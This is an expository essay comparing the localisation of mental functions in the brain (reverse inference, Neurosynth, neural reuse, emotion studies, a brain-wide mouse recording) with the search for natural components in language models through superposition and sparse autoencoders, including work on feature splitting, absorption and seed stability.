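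Argyropoulos, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, studied a second patient like NB. MH had an abscess in the right perirhinal cortex at 21 and was 51 when they tested his memory. They compared him with seven patients who had hippocampal damage. All of them saw faces and landscapes and later had to tell them apart from new ones. In one test they rated their confidence, and in another they had to answer within either 0.8 or 2.4 seconds. The shorter limit was meant to leave time for familiarity but not for recollection.

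The researchers expressed each patient's scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely healthy people's scores vary. On familiarity, MH scored 1.91 standard deviations below the healthy average, and the hippocampal patients scored 0.57 below it. On recollection, MH scored 0.33 below and the hippocampal patients 0.73 below. MH therefore did worse on familiarity and the hippocampal patients did worse on recollection, as a double dissociation requires, but only the difference in familiarity was statistically reliable. The hippocampal patients also did worse than healthy people on both measures, which is closer to what a single-process theory would predict.

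Argyropoulos and his colleagues then added an eighth hippocampal patient, who also had perirhinal damage, and compared everyone's scores with the sizes of several brain structures. Patients with a smaller hippocampus had worse recollection but not worse familiarity. Patients with a smaller parahippocampal cortex, which lies behind the perirhinal cortex, had worse familiarity but not worse recollection. The size of the perirhinal cortex predicted neither. If these results hold up, familiarity depends less on the perirhinal cortex than NB's case suggested, but it can still be impaired separately from recollection. The psychological conclusion would then stand even though the location was wrong, as it should if the argument needs only a difference in location. With only nine patients, however, the evidence for both the perirhinal and the parahippocampal location is uncertain.

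A single-process theorist could also question the scores. In the confidence test, the researchers calculated them from a model that already treats recollection and familiarity as separate quantities. In the timed test, they counted accuracy under the short limit as familiarity and any improvement under the longer limit as recollection. But accuracy could also improve because a single memory strength takes time to build up. Damage in one place might slow the build-up, while damage in another might lower the final strength. Both patterns of scores would then come from changes to the same process.

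Yonelinas still defends the distinction between recollection and familiarity, but he now says the two processes don't match single brain regions one-to-one. The hippocampus and neighbouring regions work together in both processes, and also take part in working memory and perception. This rules out the strong form of systematicity for these regions, but not the weak form.

### How far the linking assumption can be trusted

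Some critics reject even the weak form. Henson discussed an argument by Guy Van Orden and Kenneth Paap, who think that every part of the brain affects every other. They argue that when an experimenter tries to change one process, the effects spread through the whole system, so a difference in the pattern of activity cannot show that one process was present and another absent. Henson replied that a living cell is also a complicated system full of feedback, and that biologists began to understand it by isolating its parts. He thought the success of the whole field would be the best test of the assumption, and that imaging data alone might never prove it.

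Familiarity may be an exception. A word you have seen recently is easier to process, and this ease can arise when you take in its shape or when you grasp its meaning. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, different brain signals may therefore correspond to the same psychological process.

Henson raised a similar doubt about selective attention. When people attend to faces, one visual area becomes more active, and when they attend to houses, another does. If attention is a single process, it produces different patterns in two conditions of the same experiment, and the weak form of systematicity is false. A psychologist could keep the assumption by treating attention to faces and attention to houses as separate processes. But the psychologist would then be using the brain activity to decide how many processes there are, so the same activity could not also be evidence that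 the number is right. To use a scan as a test, the psychologist needs other evidence, such as behavior, about whether the two conditions involve the same process.

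## Regions with many functions and functions in many regions

Henson's forward inference works even if nobody knows what any brain region does. Phrenologists, however, claimed to know, and when they felt a large organ of Cautiousness on a man's head, they concluded that he was cautious. People who look at brain scans often reason in a similar way, from an active region to a state of mind. In 2011, for instance, the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in the New York Times that people literally love their iPhones. He had scanned 16 people while they heard or saw a ringing phone and had found activity in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion. The psychologist Russell Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* reproduces the letter that he and 44 other neuroscientists sent in reply. They pointed out that the insula is active in as many as a third of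 all imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making its activity is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones.

### What a one-to-one match would require

Lindstrom's conclusion would have been safe if brain regions and functions matched one to one. *Towards a constructionist approach to emotions* divides this requirement into consistency and specificity. If fear has its own region, that region must become more active every time someone is afraid (consistency), and fear must have a pattern of activity that no other emotion shares (specificity). A response can be consistent without being specific. Our hearts beat faster whenever we are frightened, but also when we climb the stairs, so a fast pulse is weak evidence that someone is afraid.

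The phrenologists required a one-to-one match only for primary faculties. Combe allowed several organs to act together, so an insult that activated five places at once would not have contradicted his view. Posner likewise expected a task such as reading to engage many regions. Showing that ordinary tasks and regions don't match one-to-one is therefore not enough to refute either of them. A defender can always say that a better list of mental processes would match the regions, and no survey can test every list. Researchers can, however, test how well the categories they already have match the regions.

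### From activity to a mental process

Scientists, too, often use reverse inference, concluding that a mental process occurred because a region associated with it was active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes a PET experiment in which people could punish others who had cheated them in an economic game. Part of the striatum was active when they punished the cheats effectively, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Other researchers found more activity in the striatum of mother rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding. Poldrack thought that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used such an inference somewhere.

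Inferring from a brain region's activity that a particular function is in use is deductively invalid. A wet street does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed a car. It is still some evidence of rain, and how strong depends on how often the street is wet for other reasons. Similarly, the strength of the evidence from a region's activity depends on its selectivity, which is how much more often the region is active when the function is in use than when it is not.

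Bayes' rule turns selectivity into a probability. If F means that the function is in use and A means that the region is active, then

P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) / [P(A | F) × P(F) + P(A | not F) × P(not F)]

P(F) is the prior probability that the function was in use, before anyone looked at the scan. P(F | A) is the probability that it was in use given that the region was active. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds after seeing the activity are just the prior odds multiplied by P(A | F) / P(A | not F), the selectivity of the region.

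Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area and language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in the left frontal lobe that earlier studies had linked to the sounds and meanings of words, and counted the comparisons with reported activity inside the cube.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
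|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1 per cent, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5 per cent. Its selectivity for language is therefore about 2.3. Suppose a researcher thinks beforehand that a task is as likely to involve language as not. After seeing activity in the cube, the researcher should put the probability at

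0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69.

Even odds are generous, because only 27 per cent of the comparisons in the database concerned language. With that figure as the prior, the result is

0.191 × 0.27 / (0.191 × 0.27 + 0.085 × 0.73) = 0.45,

which is simply 166 out of the 365 comparisons that activated the region. Someone who saw activity in this part of Broca's area, knew nothing else about the experiment and guessed "language" would be wrong slightly more often than right.

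When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres, the selectivity rose to 4.5, and when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres, the selectivity fell to 1.7. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one between 3 and 10 is moderate. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so its selectivity falls in the weak range.

Neither prior is right for every experiment. If people in the scanner are reading a story, they are certainly using language, and activity in Broca's area adds nothing to what we knew. Researchers are most tempted to use reverse inference when they have not deliberately manipulated the process in question, and the prior is then usually low. Other evidence can raise it. Joshua Greene and his colleagues inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save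 several, engage the emotions. They also found that people took longer to call such an act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, while the opposite was true for less personal dilemmas. If emotional conflict explains the delay, the response times support the inference from the scan. But inferring emotion from response times is also a reverse inference, and Poldrack notes that it has the same weakness.

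### Strong evidence for a weak connection

The connection between language and the cube in Poldrack's table is almost certainly real. If the two were unrelated and the comparisons were independent, the chance of a difference as large as that between 19.1 and 8.5 per cent would be far less than one in a billion. Yet activity in the cube raises the probability that a comparison involved language only from 27 to 45 per cent. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 505,000 times in a million throws is certainly biased, but knowing this barely helps to predict the next throw.

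This point was central to a dispute over pain, which concerned the results of Neurosynth, a program that Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) described in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*. BrainMap relies on people to read each paper and classify the experiment. Neurosynth automatically extracts the coordinates of brain activity from each paper's tables and records which words the paper uses often. For a word such as "pain", it can then estimate how often studies of pain report activity at a given point, and how often studies that report activity there are about pain. When checked against a database compiled by hand, it found 84 per cent of the activity recorded there, with few false reports. A later version covered 5,809 papers.

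The words in a study are only a rough guide to what people did in the scanner. According to Neurosynth's own *Frequently Asked Questions*, a study that often uses the word "pain" may be about hurt feelings. But there are enough studies to make up for many such mistakes, at least for broad topics such as language or working memory.

In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate, a region near the midline of the brain, is selective for pain. The program's statistical scores for "pain" in this region were high, and higher than those for rival terms such as "conflict". Yarkoni replied in *Still not selective* that the scores measure how confident we can be that pain and the region are connected, not how strongly they are connected. About 3.5 per cent of all studies in Neurosynth used the word "pain". Among studies that reported activation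 in the dorsal anterior cingulate, mostly no more than 10 per cent did. "Motor", which occurred in about 18 per cent of all studies, was a much better guess for a word used in a study that reported activation there, although its scores in the region were mostly lower than those for "pain".

Even in the posterior insula, where the link with pain was strongest, the probability of pain reached only 15 to 20 per cent. This is about five times the prior, so the activity is informative, but four out of five guesses of "pain" would still be wrong. With a prior of 50 per cent, which the Neurosynth website used for every term, the same data gave probabilities of 70 to 90 per cent. Yarkoni did not think either prior was realistic, since how often scientists study pain is a poor measure of how often people feel it.

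Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that by selectivity they meant that pain activates the region more reliably than a few other processes do, not that only pain activates it. Whether it does so is a reasonable question, but it is about how large the effects are, and their scores also depend on how many studies there are of each process. A well-studied process can get a higher score than a less-studied one that activates the region more often.

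### How many kinds of task a region serves

Michael Anderson (2010) argued in *Neural reuse* that Broca's area and the anterior cingulate are typical in having many functions. In his theory, evolution and learning produce new abilities mostly by reusing existing circuits, and rarely by building new ones. A reused circuit usually keeps its old use, so one that first helped us control our hands may now also help us count.

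*Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2013) reports a count by Anderson and Luiz Pessoa, who divided the brain into 78 standard regions. They took 1,138 experimental tasks from 11 of BrainMap's task domains, including vision, attention, emotion, reasoning and working memory. On average, a region was active in 95 of the tasks, spread over 9 of the 11 domains. They then divided the brain into 1,054 smaller regions and kept the 595 that were active in at least five experiments. On average, each of these was active in about ten experiments from five domains.

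Part of the drop from nine domains to five would occur even if small regions were no more selective than large ones, because a region with ten recorded experiments has fewer chances to appear in nine domains than a region with 95.

A region with many uses may have only one function. A kettle helps us make tea, fill hot-water bottles and cook noodles, and in each case it boils water. BrainMap's domains are kinds of task, and a person solving a reasoning problem also has to see it, pay attention to it and remember the question. A region that did only one of these things would still be active in several domains. The count is therefore strong evidence against naming regions after domains, which is roughly what the phrenologists did, but weak evidence against Posner's view that each region performs one elementary operation.

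Anderson and Penner-Wilger tried to find such an operation for a small part of the left precentral gyrus, towards the back of the frontal lobe. This region is active when people keep track of which finger is which and when they think about numbers. They searched 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activated it, including language, memory, movement and perception tasks. Besides fingers and numbers, the tasks often required people to produce items of a given kind, hold back a response, or keep things in order. They suggested that the circuit provides a kind of ordered storage, which all these tasks could use. The proposal is hard to test with the same 80 tasks, since it was chosen to fit them, but it predicts that other tasks involving order will also activate the region.

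Anderson argues that domains served by the same regions differ in which of those regions work together. He and two colleagues analysed 1,127 tasks from ten domains and treated two regions as partners in a domain if they were active together more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. They then compared the domains in pairs, measuring overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.60 for regions but only 0.09 for partnerships, compared with 0.50 and 0.14 for random networks of the same size. Different domains therefore share more regions than chance would produce, and fewer partnerships. Both figures should have been low if each domain had its own regions, and high if the brain worked as a single whole, as Flourens thought the hemispheres did.

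### Emotions in regions and in patterns

Fear, anger and disgust are closer to the phrenologists' faculties than most of what psychologists study with brain scans, and some theories hold that each has its own circuit. In 2012 Kristen Lindquist and her colleagues tested this for anger, fear, disgust, happiness and sadness by combining the results of many imaging studies. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* explains that they compared how densely activity clustered in areas about ten millimetres across in studies of one emotion with the average for the other four. According to *The embodied brain*, every region that one emotion activated was also active for at least one other. The researchers concluded that the brain constructs emotions from more general ingredients, such as attention and memory.

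Their result rules out any region that is active for only one emotion, at the scale they examined. The regions could still carry information about which emotion a person feels. Suppose that a region is active in 40 per cent of studies of fear, 40 per cent of studies of disgust, and 10 per cent of studies of each of the other three emotions. It is not specific to one emotion, so it would count in Lindquist's favour. But if all five emotions were equally likely beforehand, activity there would raise the probability of either fear or disgust from 40 to 73 per cent.

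Several areas of this kind can together identify an emotion, just as three notes identify a chord even though each note belongs to many other chords. Wager and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, tested this with 148 studies. Their model learned how activity for each of the five emotions was spread over the whole brain, then correctly identified the emotion in a new study 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. Yet they agreed with Lindquist that no single region contains an emotion, and they described the amygdala as involved in fear but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

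The two results are compatible, since one concerns single regions and the other concerns patterns. The second gives some support to the view that fear and anger are distinct brain states, but less than it may appear to. The model had to choose one of five names, so it would have classified a study of embarrassment as fear, anger or something else on the list. It could also succeed for reasons unrelated to emotion. If experimenters tend to use angry faces to study anger and pictures of spoiled food to study disgust, the model could distinguish the studies using a pattern that reflects the pictures.

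### One task recorded across the mouse brain

The surveys of human studies all combine experiments with different tasks, scanners and statistical methods. They also rely on blood flow, which reflects the activity of very many neurons at once. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States, avoided these problems by recording from individual neurons in mice that all did the same task. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories.

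A mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. If it succeeded, it got a drop of water. If it turned the wheel the wrong way, it heard a burst of noise and had to wait. The researchers inserted thin probes 699 times, on a grid that covered half of the brain, instead of choosing places where they expected to find something. Their main analyses used 62,857 neurons in 201 regions. They tried to work out from each region's activity which side the patch was on, which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel, whether it had been rewarded, and how fast the wheel was moving.

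Signals about the patch were the most confined. When the researchers held the mouse's choice and other conditions constant, only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded differently to a patch on the left and one on the right in the first tenth of a second. Even in visual areas, no more than about 10 per cent did, possibly because many neurons there respond to only one part of the scene and the patch may have been elsewhere. The signal reached the primary visual cortex after about 42 milliseconds and several parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120 milliseconds. About 4 per cent of neurons reflected the coming choice, with the largest proportions in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus. The researchers could tell from almost any region whether the mouse had been rewarded, and they could estimate the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions.

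Vision has a fairly definite route through the brain, while activity related to movement and reward appears nearly everywhere. These results fit neither Flourens's undivided hemispheres nor a map with one place for each function. The reward signal may not have much to do with reward itself. Mice lick up the water they are given, and much of the activity rose and fell in time with the licking, about ten times a second. Meshulam and colleagues could not separate the effect of the water's pleasure from that of the tongue's movements. Calling every region with this signal a "reward region" would repeat Lindstrom's mistake.

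A region can also carry information that it does not use. Someone in a street near a stadium can tell from the noise that somebody has scored, but the game does not depend on the street. Earlier experimenters had silenced some regions that carry signals about a decision and found little change in the animals' behaviour. Meshulam and colleagues write that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. This seems too strong, because recordings alone cannot exclude the possibility that a few regions make the choice and send the result to the rest of the brain. The data do show that researchers who record from only one or two favoured regions, and find signs of a decision there, have little reason to think that they have found where the animal decides.

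### Regions defined in each person

Some neuroscientists think the human surveys make regions look less selective than they are. No two brains have exactly the same folds, so researchers stretch each person's brain to fit a standard template and then average across people. Suppose everyone has a patch of cortex for language next to a patch that helps with any difficult task, but the border between them is a centimetre further forward in some people than in others. A point near the average border will be in the language patch in some people and in the other patch in the rest. That point would appear in a survey to have two functions, even though it has only one in each person.

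Before testing what a region does, researchers can locate it separately in each person with a short test called a localiser. For language, people read sentences and lists of invented words, and the researchers look for places that respond more to the sentences. *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing* uses such results from 60 people and describes the comparison as reliable across different sentences, whether people read or hear them. The researchers then use separate data to measure how these places respond to other tasks, because places chosen for a high response to sentences would look selective in the original data partly by luck.

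In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher found that most language regions defined in this way responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working memory, music and several other tasks. The following year, Fedorenko, Kanwisher and John Duncan reported that Broca's area contains language regions next to regions that respond to many kinds of demanding task. This could explain why Poldrack's cube was active in so many of the comparisons in his table that were unrelated to language. It also fits his finding that smaller cubes were more selective, although even a 4-millimetre cube cannot adjust for a border whose position varies from person to person.

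Faces provide the other well-known case. In 1997 Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun found an area on the underside of the brain, in most of the people they scanned, that responded more to faces than to common objects. After locating the area in each person, they found that it also responded more to faces than to houses or hands. Isabel Gauthier and others accept that the area exists but disagree about what to call it. They argued that we are all experts at telling faces apart, so the area might serve expert recognition of any kind. In 2000 they reported that it responded more to birds in bird experts and more to cars in car experts. Kanwisher's defenders reply that the response to faces is still much larger.

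A localiser does assume its category at the first step, as a critic of phrenology might complain. Researchers who choose to compare sentences with invented words will naturally find regions that respond more to sentences. But those regions could have responded just as much to arithmetic or music, and for the most part they did not. The researchers needed the idea of language before they could begin, as Todd and Bowman would have insisted, but they could not have learned this result from the idea alone. They have not learned which part of language the regions serve, because a sentence differs from a list of invented words in its grammar, its meaning and the familiarity of its words.

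Regions specialized for one function are probably a minority. Kanwisher and others have found good evidence of such regions for faces, places, bodies, language and a few other functions, but much of the cortex, including most of the frontal lobes, responds to many different tasks even when researchers analyze each person's brain separately.

### Giving up the one-to-one match

Localisation does not require a one-to-one match, because a function can depend especially on a brain region that also serves several other functions. Damage near Broca's area can take away speech whether or not the area is involved in other tasks. Henson's forward inference does not require a one-to-one match either.

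Researchers can still use reverse inference in a more modest form, by asking which of a few named processes is more likely. They state how likely each process was before seeing the data, then use the activity of many regions together. The result is a probability that holds for that list of processes. Lindstrom, for example, could have scanned the same people responding to a ringing phone, a loved one and a sudden noise, and asked whether the response to the phone looked more like the response to the loved one or to the noise.

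The phrenologists' method of inferring character from the size of brain regions fails when regions have many functions. If the average region takes part in nine kinds of task, an unusually large region could mean that a person is better at any of them, or at none. Even if a region were proven to help people be cautious, its size would be poor evidence that a particular person is cautious, because that person might have used it mainly for something else.

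Some researchers therefore describe a region by a profile, a list of how strongly it responds to each of many tasks, and put off naming it. Two regions with the same profile probably do similar work, and an abrupt change in profile within a region probably marks a boundary. A profile avoids reducing the region to one word, but it still depends on which tasks the researchers choose. If every task that involves numbers also involves keeping things in order, the profile of Anderson and Penner-Wilger's region will look the same whether it serves numbers or order. A researcher who suspects this can add a task that involves order without numbers, such as remembering the sequence of some pictures.

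Some researchers assign functions to networks rather than single regions. This fits Anderson's finding that domains differ much more in which regions work together than in which regions they use, but it can also repeat the old problem on a larger scale. A network has more parts than a region, so its activity can distinguish more states. But a researcher who proposes a fear network still has to show, as with a fear region, that it is active whenever people are afraid, that it is less active when they are merely alert or surprised, and that "fear" describes what it does better than "expecting harm" or "getting ready to run".

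## Whether artificial networks have natural components

Neuroscientists can describe a brain region by its profile of responses and put off naming it, but they still have to decide where the region begins and ends. Researchers who study artificial networks face a similar decision. They can list every unit and read the weight of every connection, but a complete list of parts does not show which parts together form a component.

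*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how trained networks work inside, distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers divide a network into components and then try to find out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept and look for a component that corresponds to it. Gall did both, sometimes starting with a trait and sometimes with a bump on the skull.

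Researchers who start with a concept do not have to divide up the whole network. They can collect some sentences about France and some about other countries, and look for differences in the activations between the two sets. But they will find only what they thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards. A search for the step of subtracting 12 would have missed it. Reverse engineering can uncover such unexpected methods, but it requires a way to divide the network before researchers know what its parts do.

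### Neurons, heads, layers and directions

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, each list has 768 numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to its numbers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can include information from the list for "dog". Artificial units called neurons then process each token's list separately.

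Programmers specify a network's neurons, attention heads and layers, so these were the obvious parts to try to interpret first. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report that single attention heads are no easier to interpret. They also cite evidence that a model may spread one representation over several layers, in which case any single layer would contain only part of it.

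Another candidate is a direction, which is a fixed proportion between activations. The activations (1, 2) and (3, 6) lie in the same direction, and (3, 6) is three times as strong. A direction can involve all 768 numbers. There are infinitely many directions, and most presumably stand for nothing in particular. When researchers treat a direction as standing for one thing, such as legal language, they call it a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers also use "feature" for the thing itself, such as the legal language in the text. Here it always means the pattern inside the network.

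### More features than dimensions

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute the mixed responses of neurons to a model having more features than neurons, which forces some neurons to represent several features. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

Suppose that a network has two neurons and has to keep track of three topics. It can give them three directions, evenly spaced around a circle:

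| Topic of the text | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| law | 1 | 0 |
| cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later units compute how strongly a topic is present by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that topic's row and adding the results. For a text about law, the reading for law is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the readings for cooking and football are both −0.5. Many artificial units turn negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

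A text about both law and cooking gives activations of (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The readings still identify the right topics, but at half strength. If all three topics are present, the activations cancel out, so every reading is zero and no topic is detected. The arrangement therefore works only if the topics seldom occur together. If each topic occurred independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more would appear together in only about one per cent of the texts that contained any of them.

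Neither neuron in this example responds to only one topic. The first responds to all three, and the second's activation rises for cooking and falls for football. A researcher who studied the neurons one at a time would find them confusing, although the network as a whole distinguishes the topics.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data with known features, and the networks produced such arrangements. Three features could share two dimensions as a triangle, five could share two as a pentagon, and two could share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that such toy networks use almost all their capacity, and proves that when they do, their features must fall into regular groups. Features in a large language model may be arranged less regularly. Sharkey and colleagues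 leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true of such models or only a useful way to think about them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model does store features in superposition, its neurons are the wrong place to look for them. Older statistical methods do not help much either, because they never return more directions than there are dimensions. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that they train on the first one's activations:

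1. **Input.** They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its list of activations, *x*, for each token at one chosen place in the model.
2. **Encoding.** The autoencoder turns *x* into a list *f*, usually much longer, with one number for each feature in its dictionary: *f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ). Here *W*ₑ is a table of weights and *b*ₑ a list of constants. In the simplest version, σ turns negative numbers into zero.
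3. **Reconstruction.** Each feature in the dictionary has a direction. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's number in *f*, then adds them all up to get an approximation of the original activations: *x̂* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ. The directions are the columns of *W*ₔ.
4. **Training.** An automatic procedure adjusts the weights and constants to make the loss as small as possible: loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*). The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. *S*(*f*) is a penalty for using many features, often just the sum of the numbers in *f*, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.
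5. **Output.** The result is a dictionary of directions and, for any token, a short list of the features that are active and how strongly.

The penalty is based on a guess that any one token involves only a few of the things a model knows about. Some versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest numbers in *f*. In either case, researchers choose the dictionary's size and how few features may be active, and the procedure finds the directions.

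The reconstruction is never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed from a dictionary of 16 million features. Its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the dictionary was missing something that GPT-4 used.

### Whether the features are elements

Bain required faculties to be definite, distinct and primitive. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) hold features to a similar standard. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not divide into smaller ones).

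"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving features from larger ones into smaller ones. It used eight dictionaries for the same place in GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 features to 98,304. If an added feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, it contained something new. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered the same thing and was now counting it twice. The cosine similarity between two features, which is 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, usually predicted the outcome. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

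Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete. Reconstruction was still improving at 98,304 features, so there is no reason to think the largest dictionary was complete either.

Many other features in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of features in the smaller ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

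To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a dictionary instead of on the language model. They trained it to reconstruct the directions of 49,152 features from 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. One for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

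These decompositions make some sense. Given a description of the parts, another language model picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the more basic features accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The test also does not show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from these parts. GPT-2 might have a separate element for Einstein and place it near "scientist" because the two are useful in similar texts.

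A stronger reason to doubt that the features are elements is that the training does not reward elements. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", if there is room for the extra features.

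The penalty can also make a feature misleading. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the example of one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the two features' directions are perpendicular and have length 1. To describe "lion", the autoencoder has to use both features at a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. But if it turned the "lion" feature to point halfway between the two directions, it could reconstruct the word equally well with that feature alone, at a strength of about 1.41. The feature for words that start with L would then be active for "ladder" and "lemon" but not for "lion".

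Researchers call this feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, when one feature occurs only with a more general one, absorption can lower the penalty without reducing accuracy. An absorbed feature fails Bain's requirement that a faculty be definite, because someone who reads its usual examples will not notice the exceptions.

### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers that depend on a number called the seed. If the features already existed in the model, changing the seed should have little effect on which ones the autoencoder finds.

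Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 features. The training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. Since features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. An autoencoder stores two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

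Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for a dictionary of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When seven more autoencoders were trained on Pythia, making nine in total, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

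Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, differing only in their seeds, on GPT-2. For each of the 16,384 features in one autoencoder's dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a similar feature. In their main experiment, 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other dictionaries. This is higher than the 42 per cent for Pythia, but the GPT-2 study used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only the directions that rebuild the activations.

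Unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often.

More training reduced the problem but did not end it. After ten billion tokens about 8 per cent of the features were still unstable. The type of autoencoder made a larger difference:

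| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation reconstructed | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The simple penalty gives the most stable features and the worst reconstruction. Stability alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary is right, because a method can produce the same incomplete dictionary every time. The last two rows show that two methods can reconstruct activations equally well but differ in stability.

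Stability is still worth measuring. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. A researcher who judged the features only by those scores might have mistaken them for discoveries. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability along with reconstruction error whenever they evaluate an autoencoder.

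### Planes and curves

An unstable feature may still reflect something real in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds had different individual directions but occupied largely the same limited part of the space of possible activations. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every point in the same field, one by distances north and east, the other by distances north-east and north-west.

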